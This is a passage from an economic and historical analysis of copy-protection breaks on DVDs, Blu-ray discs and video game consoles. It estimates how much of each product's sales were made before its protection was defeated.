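Because the protected share was near zero, the break could have cost the studios little only if the displacement rate, d, was small. As with games, sales alone don't show whether it was. DVDs were replacing videotapes, on which spending fell from $12.2 billion in 1999 to $0.4 billion in 2006, and that shift could hide large losses. The table is compatible with a d of either 20 percent, roughly Volckmann's estimate for PC games cracked at release, or 1 percent. Americans spent $153 billion on DVDs from 2000 to 2010. Without the break, they would have spent $191 billion if d was 20 percent, or about $155 billion if it was 1 percent.

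At first, d was probably small. At the New York trial, the studios' own expert needed 20 to 45 minutes to decrypt *Sleepless in Seattle*. Compressing the film to fit on a writable CD and resynchronizing the sound took another 10 to 20 hours. He then traded the result for a copy of *The Matrix* with a stranger in a chat room, which took about six hours. Studios and music labels were then earning about $20 per disc, so few people would have gone to that much trouble to avoid buying one.

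But only one person had to do that work. Everyone else was limited mainly by their connection speed. A compressed film would take more than a day to download on a 56-kilobit modem, which many homes had in 2000, even at the modem's full rated speed. On a fast university network it could take minutes. The court expected the harm to grow as connections improved, and it was probably right about the direction. Inconvenience explains the early years well, but much less by 2008, when the same film would have downloaded far faster.

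The law is another possible explanation. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, on which Denuvo later based its lawsuit, was about a year old when DeCSS appeared. It bans supplying bypass tools as well as using them. In *Reimerdes*, the studios used it against Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, whose website offered DeCSS. Corley's side argued that a 40-bit cipher was too weak to "effectively" control access, as the law required. The New York court ruled that even a weak lock is effective if, in normal operation, people need the owner's authority to open it. The law could therefore still protect CSS after DeCSS had largely defeated it.

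The ruling did little to remove DeCSS from the internet. Corley took the program down after a preliminary order in January 2000, but by July his site linked to nearly 500 others that claimed to offer it. The law worked much better against identifiable companies. RealNetworks, an established media software company, began selling a $30 program called RealDVD on 30 September 2008. It saved DVDs to a hard drive and added stronger encryption so that only the company's own software could play the copies. A judge stopped sales three days later and extended the ban in August 2009. One reason, according to TWICE, was that customers could rent a disc, copy it and return it. JURIST's *Federal judge enjoins RealNetworks from selling DVD copying software* (2009) reports that the judge left open whether people might lawfully back up their own discs, but selling them the tool was still illegal.

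That is good evidence that the law kept at least one convenient product off the market, but weaker evidence that it kept DVD sales high, because free copying programs were available throughout. RealNetworks also knew of at least three other products that copied DVDs, including an expensive home system from Kaleidescape.

The CSS licence probably mattered more for ordinary DVD players. Manufacturers had to accept its terms to get keys. Those terms banned players that could copy discs and required players to enforce regional limits on where a disc would work. More than 300 companies had signed by 2009. The DVD Copy Control Association could ask a court to take a non-compliant product off the market, though it did not always succeed. In 2007 a California trial court refused to stop Kaleidescape because it found that the technical specifications were not part of the contract. RealNetworks used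 Kaleidescape's system as a model. An appeals court reversed the Kaleidescape decision in August 2009.

After DeCSS, a manufacturer could obtain working keys without a licence, so enforcing the licence's restrictions depended on the law. The studios still had a good reason to use CSS, because the licence and the law together determined what a mass-market player could do. But they could not stop someone with a computer from copying a film, so the licence is a better explanation for why players had no copy button than for how many discs were sold.

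Edlin suspected that few people who copied software would ever have bought it, and the same may be true of films. At the New York trial, the studios conceded that they had no direct evidence of any specific case of someone decrypting a film with DeCSS and sending it over the internet. The judge gave this little weight, pointing out that an investigator had downloaded between five and ten films taken from DVDs and that one website listed 650. This shows that people were sharing films, but not how many of them would otherwise have paid. Both sides also had reasons to exaggerate.

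The studios' spending on extra protection is more informative. Some paid for ARccOS and RipGuard, which put deliberate errors on a disc to disrupt copying programs without affecting normal players. Depending on the disc, the errors could add anything from the length of a film to more than eight hours to the copying time. According to the California court, the studios spent tens of millions of dollars on these systems over four years. Even $100 million would have been only 0.2 percent of their DVD revenue over that time, at the 2007 rate of $12.5 billion a year. Since they paid at all, they must have thought that casual copying cost them something. But only 55 of the 300 top titles from 2005 to 2007 had either system. The studios may have thought that there was little to save on the others, or that the systems did not work well enough to save it.

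The most plausible account is that slow internet connections kept d low in the early 2000s and that the law and the licence kept copying from becoming a standard feature of DVD players. How much d rose later is unknown. Spending on DVDs fell by $6.2 billion between 2006 and 2010, while spending on Blu-ray discs and paid digital films rose by $3.8 billion. Piracy may account for part of the remaining $2.4 billion, but so may the recession. The later decline is easier to explain, because most people who had given up discs were by then paying for films in another way. Cord Cutters News' *DVD Sales Have Plummeted 85.7% Over The Last 10 Years* puts American spending on discs at about $870 million in 2025, while spending on subscription streaming had grown in a decade from $5.1 billion to $57.5 billion.

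## Blu-ray encryption and the release window of each film

DeCSS could decrypt every DVD, including those not yet released. The designers of the next generation of discs wanted any break to expose only films already on sale. The two rival high-definition formats, HD DVD and Blu-ray, both used the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which let studios make new discs that would not play on a player whose keys had leaked. Blu-ray also had an optional second layer, BD+, which put some of the security software on the disc itself. With either system, a break could expose older films while the next one sold for some weeks with its protection intact, so the relevant window was each film's own release window.

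### Planning for a break

Cryptography Research, an American security company, designed BD+. Its engineers Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues wrote in *Self-Protecting Digital Content* (2003) that they had "little optimism" that any complete copy protection system would stay unbroken throughout the life of a successful format. They thought studios should manage piracy as banks manage card fraud. The magnetic stripe on a credit card is fundamentally insecure, but the card networks kept fraud below 0.1 percent of transaction volume by spotting suspicious purchases and declining them. Reducing fraud further would have meant turning away more honest customers, which would have cost more than it saved. Studios could tolerate a higher rate of piracy than banks could of fraud, because a pirated film is a lost potential sale, while card fraud takes actual money.

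Their main proposal was to move the security from the player to the disc. A DVD player applies rules fixed at the factory, but the new kind of player would run a small program supplied with each film. The program would check the player and any connected devices, then determine whether to play the film and at what quality. If someone broke the protection, a studio could write a better program for its next film, and nobody would need a new player. The engineers estimated that this would add no more than a few cents to the cost of making each player.

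They also wanted each program to leave hidden marks in the picture by choosing between slightly different versions of certain frames. A pirated copy would then show which player it came from, and later discs could block playback on that machine.

Cryptography Research held patents on this technology and hoped to license it, so the report is partly a sales pitch. But Kocher and colleagues frankly accepted that older films were more likely to be pirated, that no player could stop people recording from analogue outputs, and that nothing could recall a film once an unprotected copy was on a file-sharing network. They did not say how many weeks a new film should stay safe.

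### Why the speed of replacing keys matters

Under AACS, the studio encrypted each film with a title key and put an encrypted copy of that key on the disc. A licensed player used its own secret device keys to recover the title key, so anyone who extracted those device keys could open every film that the player could play. The licensing authority could blacklist leaked device keys by changing the encryption on new discs so that those keys no longer worked, but discs already in shops and homes stayed exposed.

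A hacker known as muslix64 soon broke the protection on HD DVD, in December 2006, and did the same to Blu-ray a month later. Schneier (2007) remarked in *Blu-ray Cracked* that everyone would now find out whether the recovery feature worked. At first the attackers published title keys for individual films. In late February 2007 a player's own key appeared online, and the authority began to blacklist the compromised versions of PowerDVD and WinDVD, two programs for playing films on a PC.

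The first discs that excluded the leaked keys were due in shops in late May, three months after the leak. Customers who got them a few days early confirmed that the old keys had stopped working. But before the official release day, SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold a copying program called AnyDVD, released an update that could copy the new discs. Freedom to Tinker's *AACS Updated, Broken Again*, a post on the Princeton center's blog, explains that SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from a different player and kept it secret until the authority had blacklisted the others. The authority could blacklist that key too, but this would take another few months.

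J. Alex Halderman and Ed Felten, who analysed AACS on that blog, had expected something like this. They argued that the value of blacklisting depends on how long each leaked key stays useful. The AACS licence gave player makers 90 days' notice to update their products before their keys stopped working. Even with less notice, making and shipping new discs would take at least several weeks. Attackers could be faster. Freedom to Tinker's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* guesses that they would extract keys from a new version of the player software within about three weeks.

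The Princeton formula described earlier, under which studios keep a fraction C/(C + L) of the value of perfect protection, assumes that blacklisting is immediate. C is the average time attackers need to break into another player, and L measures how fast a disc's sales decline (a disc makes about 63 percent of its sales in the first L weeks). It is easy to add a delay. Let D be the time between the first use of a leaked key and the arrival of discs that exclude it, and suppose that attackers start on another player only when those discs appear. The studios then keep, on average,

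C/(C + L) × C/(C + D)

The second factor is the fraction of time when no leaked key opens new discs. With C at four weeks and L at three, a delay of four weeks cuts the studios' share from 57 percent to 29 percent, and a delay of 90 days cuts it to 14 percent. Even these lower shares are optimistic, because SlySoft broke into another player without waiting for the new discs. If attackers always have a spare key ready, the studios' share falls to almost nothing.

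Felten's original model did not predict much stockpiling. The attacker in that model does best by holding back a new key while films accumulate, then exposing them all at once. But SlySoft had paying customers who wanted to copy new discs immediately, and with a 90-day notice period it could use a key at once and still benefit from it for months.

Blacklisting can also backfire. Princeton CITP describes an attacker who keeps a player's device keys secret and publishes only the title keys of some films. If the authority blacklists that player, the attacker no longer has a reason to keep the device keys secret and can publish them, which exposes every earlier disc. An attacker who understood this could release title keys just slowly enough for the authority to choose not to blacklist the player.

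A reader objected that old discs hardly matter, because most of the money comes in the first days and weeks. The same sales model roughly shows when this is true. If studios release films at a steady rate, the remaining sales of all earlier films are worth L weeks of new releases. If L is three weeks, blacklisting would risk three weeks' worth of releases to protect all later ones, so the authority should do it unless the attacker is publishing very little. If L is twelve weeks, the decision is harder.

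### BD+ and the ten-year forecast

BD+ was supposed to make recovery more flexible, because a studio could change the security program as well as the keys. According to Audioholics, the film data on a BD+ disc contained deliberate errors that the program helped the player correct. The program could also include countermeasures against hacked players. In June 2006, before any BD+ disc was on sale, the Blu-ray Disc Association described how a studio could recover from a hack. The studio could have a suspected hack studied, then release new code to detect and counter it.

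In July 2007, a month after the BD+ specification received final approval, the analyst Richard Doherty of the Envisioneering Group said that BD+ "won't likely be breached for 10 years". Slashdot's *Analyst Says Blu-ray DRM Safe For 10 Years* (2007) also quotes him as saying that if somebody did break it, "the damage would affect one film and one player".

The first partial bypass came that November in a test version of SlySoft's AnyDVD, which could copy some BD+ discs. Users reported trouble with *Fantastic Four*, *Live Free or Die Hard* and three other films. According to BetaNews' *Some Blu-ray BD+ Equipped Discs Now Duplicable, But For How Long?*, these five films were most of the BD+ titles then available. The copies apparently played on a PC that had both AnyDVD and PowerDVD installed.

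On 19 March 2008, eight months after Doherty's forecast, SlySoft announced a version of its software that the general public could use to remove BD+ altogether from most discs. It might have come sooner, since the company told TechNewsWorld that it had meant to publish in December. Bender (2008), in *SlySoft cracks first generation BD+ encryption schemes*, noted glitches with *RoboCop* and *Sunshine*, and the newest BD+ film, *Hitman*, kept its full protection.

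Doherty was badly wrong about the ten years. He was also wrong about the damage, because a single program unlocked most BD+ films at once. But *Hitman* is a small example of the system working as its designers intended, because the new film was still locked while people copied older ones.

Volunteers on the Doom9 forum announced on 1 November 2008 that they had broken BD+ too, according to Slashdot's *Doom9 Researchers Break BD+* (2008). By 13 December, new BD+ code had blocked copying of 16 new releases from Twentieth Century Fox, the studio that used BD+ most. Engadget (2008) reported that a SlySoft developer expected to need until February to defeat the new code. SlySoft released a new version of AnyDVD on 29 December and promised that it would decrypt every commercial Blu-ray disc, according to BetaNews' *AnyDVD claims it defeats protection on latest BD+ discs* (2008).

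The next response was a different BD+ program for every master disc. In *BD+ Resealed Once Again*, IamTheRealMike called this swift but largely ineffective, although it required SlySoft's customers to send in log files.

### Weeks gained and sales made

Nobody seems to have published a list of films with their Blu-ray release dates and the dates they were first copied, but the dates above set limits on the gap between the two. When SlySoft shut down in February 2016, the operator of a piracy group told TorrentFreak that alternative programs usually took two to three months to become able to handle discs with updated AACS protection (*Pirate Groups Fear Release Delays After AnyDVD Shutdown*).

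The share of a disc's sales that these gaps covered is harder to estimate. The best evidence on the early weeks is still the DVD chart mentioned earlier, from which one reader inferred an L of two or three weeks. Another reader thought a disc's commercial life lasted until the film appeared on television. A chart can't settle this, because newer films may push a film out of the top ten while it is still selling well. The table therefore uses two values of L, three weeks and Felten's vaguer "months", taken here as twelve weeks.

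| Discs | Time from release to copy | Sales made first, if L is 3 weeks | Sales made first, if L is 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First discs with replacement AACS keys, May 2007 | None | 0% | 0% |
| First BD+ films, on sale by November 2007 | At least 110 days, to the full bypass | At least 99% | At least 73% |
| 16 Fox films with new BD+ code, December 2008 | At least 16 days | At least 53% | At least 17% |
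| Discs with updated AACS after SlySoft closed, 2016 (a forecast) | Two to three months | 94–99% | 52–66% |

The first BD+ films did well even on the slow curve, though the partial bypass probably let some people copy some of them earlier. The figures for December 2008 are more likely too low than too high, because the 16 days included the run-up to Christmas. By this measure, BD+ clearly improved on CSS, but AACS alone did not, at least in May 2007.

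The 2016 forecast also shows how much people copying Blu-ray discs depended on one company, SlySoft. A second source told TorrentFreak that SlySoft's program had been the main copying tool for "just about everyone" over the previous decade. As with Denuvo in the years when few cracks appeared, how long the protection lasted depended heavily on whether a few people kept working to break it.

But even when a film's Blu-ray disc was locked, anyone could usually copy the film from DVD. The US Federal Communications Commission's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2010) recounts the film industry's description of copying in waves, first a poor camcorder recording, then a copy of the DVD, then one of the Blu-ray disc. Locking the Blu-ray version could therefore win sales only from people who would have taken a free high-definition copy but would not settle for a free DVD copy. The displacement rate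 may have been much smaller than the roughly 20 percent Volckmann estimated for PC games, which would make a high protected share correspondingly less valuable.

Ian G (2007), in *Was a mistake made in the design of AACS?*, made a related objection to the Princeton model. He thought it assumed that all revenue stops once a crack appears, which had not happened with DVDs. The model counts only the extra revenue from protection, so it does not quite assume that. But he was right that this extra revenue might be small, and the model includes no estimate of it.

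BD+ may also have helped Blu-ray compete with HD DVD, whether or not it stopped pirates. In a 2007 announcement from BD+ LLC, Fox's head of home entertainment said BD+ was a key factor in the studio's decision to publish on Blu-ray. If so, the format benefited before the first BD+ film went on sale, and a break in 2008 could not undo that.

Macrovision, a copy-protection company, bought the technology in November 2007 for $45 million in cash and stock. Macrovision, by then renamed Rovi, sold it to Irdeto in July 2011 for at most $25 million, according to Next TV's *Irdeto Acquires Blu-ray Security Unit From Rovi*. The breaks may explain part of the lower price, but the two deals may not have covered the same assets.

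Irdeto, which later bought Denuvo, described its goal much as Denuvo would in 2016. In VideoNuze's *Irdeto Bolsters Blu-ray Security With BD+ Acquisition from Rovi*, two Irdeto executives said they wanted to fight piracy in the first period after a disc's release, when the disc earns the vast majority of its potential revenue, but they too gave no number of weeks. They had not yet combined BD+ with their own software, so they were setting a standard for a future product rather than excusing an old one.

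### Ninety days, by rule

The FCC did give a number for a different restriction, selectable output control, which lets a cable or satellite company switch off some of the outputs on a customer's set-top box during a particular programme. Studios wanted to use it against analogue and other unprotected outputs, which are easy to record from. The FCC had banned the practice in 2003 because many early high-definition televisions could only connect to those outputs, and their owners would have lost the picture, but it let manufacturers build the feature into their boxes.

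In May 2008 the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA) asked for an exemption on behalf of six studios. The studios proposed to offer films at home soon after their release in cinemas, but only with the control. Opponents estimated that the control could affect between 11 and 25 million televisions. News Corporation, then Fox's parent company, estimated that it could affect 2.5 million subscribers.

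On 7 May 2010, the FCC's Media Bureau granted a narrower exemption than the studios had requested. For each film, permission to switch off outputs ends 90 days after they are first switched off, or as soon as the film goes on retail sale on any prerecorded medium, including Blu-ray, whichever comes first. The studios had asked for permission to last until a film came out on prerecorded media, but a footnote excluded media with comparable limits on outputs. The Consumer Electronics Association pointed out that if Blu-ray did not count and DVDs disappeared, the restriction might last for a film's entire life. TiVo, which made video recorders, wanted the time limit to run from the film's opening in cinemas. The bureau chose the first time outputs were switched off because films follow different release patterns.

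The exemption as a whole has no end date. TiVo and the video service Vudu proposed a review after two years, but the MPAA said its members would not invest in a business whose legal basis might expire. The bureau instead required a report two years after the first use, covering, among other things, whether the control had been effective against illegal copying. It also kept the right to change or end the exemption.

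This window has a different purpose from the ones that Denuvo and Irdeto discussed. Studios may impose the restriction on a film for at most 90 days, a limit meant to protect people with older televisions. The order doesn't require the restriction to remain unbroken for that long. The bureau expected only that it would impede copying, and compared it to a door lock, which doesn't stop every burglar. It called 90 days a proper balance between the owners of old and new equipment that would protect films when they were "at [their] most valuable", but it cited no sales figures for that length.

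The reason for the other end point is clearer. Once a film is out on disc, pirates can copy the disc, so switching off outputs would inconvenience viewers for very little benefit.

The studios did not start testing early releases under the exemption until mid-April 2011, almost a year after the decision, and then only through the satellite company DirecTV, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Verimatrix gives studios another reason to offer movies earlier to homes* (2011).

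## Xbox 360, Wii and PlayStation 3

A console maker needs its lock to last much longer than a film studio does, because it earns its money over a whole generation of machines. Microsoft released the Xbox 360 in November 2005, and Nintendo's Wii and Sony's PlayStation 3 (PS3) followed a year later. Fortune (2017) dates the generation from 2005 to 2012 and puts its total at nearly 300 million consoles. The Wii outsold the PS3, even though people could play copied games on the Wii within about a month of its release and on the PS3 only after almost four years.

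### Paying for the console

Sony priced the PS3 below its production cost. In its annual report for the year to March 2008, Sony blamed that pricing for losses of ¥232.3 billion and ¥124.5 billion in its games division over two years, and warned that it might not recover its investment. TV Technology's *Sony Swallows $3.3 Billion in Losses to Boost PS3* gives the combined loss as $3.32 billion. Console makers recover such losses by selling their own games and taking a share of other publishers' sales. At a hypothetical $10 a game, Sony would have needed to sell 332 million games to recover that amount. By March 2010, more than three years after launch, it had sold 290.5 million.

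Microsoft has described the same model. Its executive Lori Wright testified in 2021, in a lawsuit between Apple and the game publisher Epic, that "we sell the consoles at a loss," according to GeekWire. TweakTown's *Microsoft exec* reports that she also called Microsoft's 30 percent commission on sales "required" for the consoles to exist. Apple disputed the testimony, and Axios' *Gaming console losses are a hot topic at Epic v. Apple trial* (2021) points out that none of the three console makers publishes a breakdown.

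Nintendo was the exception. *Console Hacking 2008*, by two hackers who worked on the Wii, marcan and bushing (2008), lists "Sold at a profit" among the console's design goals. Someone who bought a Wii only to play copied games still earned Nintendo a little money, but the same customer would cost money to a company that sold its console at a loss.

Nintendo appears to have reached half of the Wii's lifetime game sales around the end of 2009, three years after launch, and 90 percent in mid-2012, after five and a half years. These estimates of the commercial window combine the yearly Wii sales in Nintendo's *Consolidated Sales Transition by Region* (2012) with the later totals of 101.63 million consoles and 917.34 million games in Siliconera's *Nintendo Shares An Updated List Of Total Hardware Sales*.

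The PS3's sales window was even longer. Sony Interactive Entertainment's *PlayStation Hardware* puts lifetime PS3 game sales at 999.4 million. Sony had sold about 595 million of those by March 2012. Even if sales had continued at that year's rate, they would not have reached 90 percent of the lifetime total until early 2014, more than seven years after launch.

### How the locks fell

The Xbox 360 accepted only programs that carried Microsoft's cryptographic signature. It also encrypted its memory and ran games under a hypervisor. As it installed updates, the console burned out tiny fuses in its processor, which stopped owners from going back to older software with a known flaw.

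The disc drive was easier to attack. In 2006, hackers altered the drive's software so that the console would accept copied discs. They didn't have to defeat the signature check, because a copied game still carried Microsoft's signature. About a year after the console's release, a separate attack let people run their own programs. Microsoft could fix that flaw with an update, and the fuses made the fix hard to undo. Microsoft also banned modified consoles from its online service, and in 2011 it introduced a disc format with revised protection. The bans must have deterred some people, since online play was a large part of the appeal of games such as *Call of Duty*.

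Nintendo signed and encrypted the Wii's games, made its discs physically hard to duplicate, and used a separate processor for security. But the disc drive was similar to the one in Nintendo's previous console, the GameCube. According to marcan and bushing, people easily adapted the chips that let a GameCube play copied games. Wii owners still had to have one of these adapted chips fitted.

Hackers first showed their own code running on the Wii, outside its restricted GameCube mode, in December 2007. The Twilight Hack then let owners run unofficial programs without opening the console, and by the end of 2008 someone had written a program that played copied discs without an added chip. Nintendo's first fix, in March 2008, was almost useless, and hackers easily got around the second in June. An October update was fairly effective against copying of downloadable games. Nintendo was still releasing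 fixes two years later, when the hackers counted nine system updates in three years and only one real new feature.

Sony's PS3 also had signed and encrypted software and a hypervisor, and it handled its most sensitive code on an isolated part of the processor. Unlike the others, it came with an option called OtherOS, which let owners install the Linux operating system with limited access to the hardware. Its lock fell in three steps:

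- In January 2010, George Hotz, an American hacker, gained access to the hypervisor. This was a laboratory demonstration, and it did not lead directly to a method that owners could use.
- In August 2010, the Australian company OzMods announced PSJailbreak, a USB device that let owners play copied games. Other hackers soon reproduced it on devices people already had. Sony blocked it with a system update, version 3.50.
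- On 29 December 2010, a group called fail0verflow, which included marcan and bushing, showed how to make the console accept any program as if Sony had signed it.

GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal* predicted that Sony would find the last break almost impossible to repair, because a new security scheme would make existing games unplayable. The article was published before Sony had responded.

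### One month, twelve months and four years

The best-known figures for how long these locks lasted come from the hackers themselves. The blog post *Playstation 3 Hacking* reproduces a table that its author showed in 2007 at the Chaos Communication Congress, an annual hacker conference in Germany. The table lists the time to break as twelve months for the Xbox 360, one month for the Wii and "not yet" for the PS3. The post's 2010 version of the table changes the PS3's entry to four years. *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010), presented at that December's congress, first repeats these three figures and then changes the PS3's from four years to twelve months.

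These figures refer to different kinds of break. The Xbox 360's twelve months end with the attack that let people run their own programs, not the earlier disc-drive hack. Felix Domke, who worked on the later attack, confirmed this in a comment under the post and suggested that the drive might deserve its own row. The Wii's one month can't refer to the equivalent attack, because marcan and bushing date the first demonstration of unapproved code to December 2007, thirteen months after launch. It most likely refers to the drive chips or to programs that ran in the Wii's GameCube mode.

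The gap between the Xbox 360 and the Wii mostly disappears when both are measured by the same event. Unapproved programs first ran with the console's own features after twelve months on the Xbox 360 and thirteen on the Wii. Copied games first ran after about a month on the Wii and after one to thirteen months on the Xbox 360. The Xbox 360 figure is a range because Domke gives only the year of the drive hack, 2006.

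In the 2010 post, the PS3's restrictions held for three years and nine months, from launch to PSJailbreak. GamesIndustry.biz gives four years because it counts to fail0verflow's talk instead. The four months between the two events included the Christmas season, when Sony sold millions of consoles.

### What the makers had sold

Most companies report sales by quarter or year, so the totals at each break are partly estimates. GameSpot's *Sony game division loses $890 million, PS3 sales hit 35.7 million* gives total PS3 sales as of March 2010. Over the following year, Sony sold another 14.3 million consoles and 147.9 million games, according to GameSpot's *Sony posts $3.17 billion loss, PlayStation division sees $434 million profit*. For breaks during that year, the estimates below assume that console and game sales both followed the previous year's seasonal pattern for consoles, as reported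 in Shacknews' *PlayStation 3 Hardware Sales Up over Last Year*.

Microsoft's sales figures are less complete. According to CBS News, the company expected in 2006 to have a lead of 10 million consoles by the time its rivals launched. If Microsoft met that target, 10 million is a high estimate of the number sold by the date of the drive hack. The latest official total that PlayStation LifeStyle could find was 84 million in June 2014.

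| Break | Date | Consoles sold by then | Share of lifetime consoles | Share of lifetime games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox 360, copied games | 2006 | Up to about 10 million | Up to about 12% | – |
| Wii, copied games with a chip | About December 2006 | Under 6 million | Under 6% | About 3% at most |
| Wii, unapproved programs | December 2007 | 6–24 million | 6–24% | 3–16% |
| PS3, laboratory demonstration | January 2010 | 34 million | 39% | Under 30% |
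| PS3, copied games with PSJailbreak | August 2010 | About 40 million | 46% | About 33% |
| PS3, signature check defeated | December 2010 | About 48 million | 55% | About 41% |

| Console | Lifetime consoles | Lifetime games | Best year for console sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox 360 | 84 million | – | Probably 2010 or later |
| Wii | 101.6 million | 917 million | Year to March 2009 (26 million) |
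| PS3 | 87.4 million | 999 million | Year to March 2011 (14.3 million) |

The Xbox 360's best year was probably after 2009, though this is an inference from average sales. Microsoft sold about 11 million consoles in 2009 and averaged more than 10 million a year from March 2010 to June 2014. Sales must have been weak at the end of that period, when the Xbox One was replacing the 360, so annual sales were probably above 11 million earlier in the period.

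Console sales overstate how well the PS3's lock worked, because the lock was there to protect games. Nearly half of all PS3s had reached shops before PSJailbreak, but only about a third of the games had. People who bought a PS3 in 2009 went on buying games for years. To cover half of the PS3's game sales, the lock would have had to last almost five years, until the second half of 2011.

Even a third may be too high, because any losses to piracy have already lowered the reported totals. If PSJailbreak and the later break reduced subsequent game sales by 20 percent, the share without piracy would have been about 28 percent.

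### Did the longer-lasting lock pay?

The PS3 took much longer to break than the Wii but sold 14 percent fewer consoles. This is weak evidence of how the lock affected sales, because people choose a console mainly for its price and games. A break also doesn't necessarily reduce console sales, since free games make the machine more attractive. In April 2008, more than a year after the drive chips appeared, Nintendo said that supply rather than demand was limiting Wii sales in the United States, so piracy could not have been holding them down there.

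Sony sold fewer consoles than Nintendo but 9 percent more games, or 11.4 per console against 9.0. This is what one would expect if copying had hurt the Wii, and the yearly figures fit too. In the year to March 2010, Nintendo sold 3.2 games for each Wii that customers had bought (using the average of the totals at the start and end of the year), while Sony sold 4.0 for each PS3. Two years later, Nintendo's figure had fallen to 1.1 and Sony's only to 2.7.

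That gap is probably too large for piracy to explain. When Nintendo had sold 73 million Wiis, bushing and colleagues counted a million users of the Homebrew Channel, a program for launching unapproved software on the console, or 1.4 percent of the number sold. If all those users had stopped buying games, and would otherwise have bought as many as the average owner, Nintendo would have lost 1.4 percent of its game sales. The real loss may have been larger, because the count misses people who only had a drive chip, and people who modify consoles probably play more than average. But many Homebrew Channel users may have wanted only hobbyist software, and even a loss five times as large would be 7 percent, far below the roughly 20 percent that Volckmann estimated for PC games.

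A low displacement rate makes sense because each Wii owner had to modify their own machine. Many owners had bought the console for *Wii Sports*, which came with it in North America, and may have had little interest in a tenth game, whether copied or bought.

The PS3's sales are a second check because they cover years before and after its break. Kato (2012) reports in *Sony Posts Record Loss For Last Fiscal Year* that Sony sold 13.9 million consoles in the year to March 2012, slightly fewer than in the year of the break, while game sales rose from 147.9 million to 156.6 million. Sony's games business had also become more profitable in the year of the break, which Sony attributed to cheaper PS3 hardware and higher game sales (*Consolidated Financial Results for the Fiscal Year Ended March 31, 2011*, 2011).

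This rules out a collapse in game sales but not a moderate loss. The number of PS3s in homes was growing by about a third a year, so game sales should have risen anyway. Sales per console fell by about 13 percent in the year of the break and by 20 percent in the year after. Piracy could explain some of that decline, but sales per console usually fall as a generation ages, and the Wii's fell faster in both years.

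The Wii's lock had almost as low a protected share as the encryption on DVDs, but Nintendo probably lost little because the displacement rate was low. By the same reasoning, the PS3's much longer protection may have saved Sony only a few percent of its game sales. That could still be tens of millions of games, which would justify a serious effort on security but would not determine which console did better.

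None of the three makers seems to have said how many years its lock had to last. Sony's annual report for the year to March 2008 warns about piracy only in the company's music and film businesses. The risks it discusses for the PS3 are the console's price, how many people would buy it and whether there would be enough good games.

### Linux and the PS3's four years

Hackers say the PS3 lasted so long because its owners could already install Linux. *Playstation 3 Hacking* argues that people who break consoles mostly want to run Linux or homebrew, meaning programs written by hobbyists, and that copied games are a side effect. The most capable hackers therefore had little reason to attack the PS3.

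Sony then left OtherOS out of the slimmer PS3 that it released in September 2009, and Hotz began his attack after that. In April 2010, Sony removed OtherOS from older consoles too, through an update that owners had to install to keep playing online. Some customers sued over the loss of an advertised feature. PSJailbreak appeared four months after the update, and fail0verflow, which named the removal of Linux as its motive, gave its talk in December.

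This is why bushing and colleagues changed four years to twelve months, with the note "hacked after it was closed". They don't give start and end dates in their slides, but the period from the release of the slim model to the arrival of PSJailbreak fits well. Counting from April 2010 would give only four months to PSJailbreak and eight to the full break.

The timing supports them, and so does the GameCube, which lasted twelve months despite rather weak security. According to the post, this was because most hackers were busy with the more powerful Xbox.

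But PSJailbreak does not fit the argument well. A company developed it to sell, and its main attraction was a program for playing copied games. Several readers of the post doubted that anyone could have designed and manufactured it in the four months after April 2010, though a developer who started in September 2009 would have had eleven months. Another reader, who claimed to have developed a console hack, said that homebrew was often just a respectable cover for piracy. Domke replied that commercial groups usually exploit a method that hobbyists have already found, but he accepted that PSJailbreak was an exception and that attacks on the PlayStation 2 probably were too.

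Pirates might also have come to the PS3 late for other reasons. Its games came on Blu-ray discs, which hold up to 50 gigabytes, while the Xbox 360 used DVDs with less than 9, so PS3 games were harder to copy and share. Companies that sell devices for modifying consoles also have more potential customers once more people own the console. Sony had sold about 27 million PS3s by September 2009, more than twice as many as eighteen months earlier.

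The Linux argument is therefore more convincing for fail0verflow's break than for PSJailbreak. The post also suggests that the PS3 might never have been hacked if Sony had kept OtherOS. That seems unlikely, because keeping OtherOS would not have stopped a company that wanted to sell a piracy device.

If the argument is even partly right, four years is a poor measure of the strength of the PS3's lock. The protected share stays the same, because Sony made those sales under a working lock, whatever kept the hackers away. But a manufacturer that copied the design without offering Linux should have expected its lock to last closer to one year than four. If hackers had broken the PS3 a year after launch, Sony would have sold fewer than 13 million consoles by then, under 15 percent of the lifetime total instead of 46 percent.

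On that reading, OtherOS may have done more to protect game sales than any of the PS3's security features. Sony had sold less than a third of its eventual PS3 total when it released a model without OtherOS in September 2009.

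## Xbox One, PlayStation 4 and Nintendo Switch

Microsoft released the Xbox One in November 2013, and nobody publicly took full control of one until March 2026, more than five years after production had ended. Sony released the PlayStation 4 (PS4) in the same month. People repeatedly broke its security, but only on consoles without recent updates. Nintendo released the Switch in March 2017, and within fourteen months its owners could run unapproved programs on it, but Nintendo still sold about 137 million more after that.

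### A target in dollars

Tony Chen worked on Xbox security from 2011, according to Microsoft's *Tony Chen*, and presented the Xbox One's design at two conferences in 2019. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen (2019) said that the Xbox One and the PS4 had been on sale for nearly six years without anyone cracking them for piracy or cheating, and that no earlier console had lasted so long.

3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) reports that the target behind that record was for an attack to cost more than ten games, or about $600. Neither the abstract of the talk nor 3mdeb's account mentions a number of years.

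At $60 a game, a $600 modification saves money only if the owner would otherwise have bought more than ten games, and the average PS3 or Wii owner bought about ten. The figure is therefore sensible for a company that makes its money on games, though Microsoft may not have chosen it for this reason.

A target like this concerns what each owner has to pay, so it can still be met after a first attack by someone with a lot of time or equipment. 3mdeb reports that Chen described one such attack, in which a group bought several consoles, scraped the chip away layer by layer and defeated its protections with sophisticated tools. Since few people would do that to avoid paying for games, Microsoft could still regard the lock as working.

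But the cost of defeating a lock falls over time. Once one person has found a method, a company can build it into a cheap chip and sell it to everyone else, as happened with earlier consoles. A lock that costs $600 to defeat this year might cost $50 in three years, so a cost target is incomplete without a date.

### Trusting only the processor

Unlike PC security, which is meant to protect the owner, console security treats the owner as the likely attacker. Chen's team assumed that owners could tap or replace anything connected to the main processor, so they distrusted all data from the disc drive, the hard drive and even the memory. They trusted only the processor, because its circuits were too small to alter cheaply.

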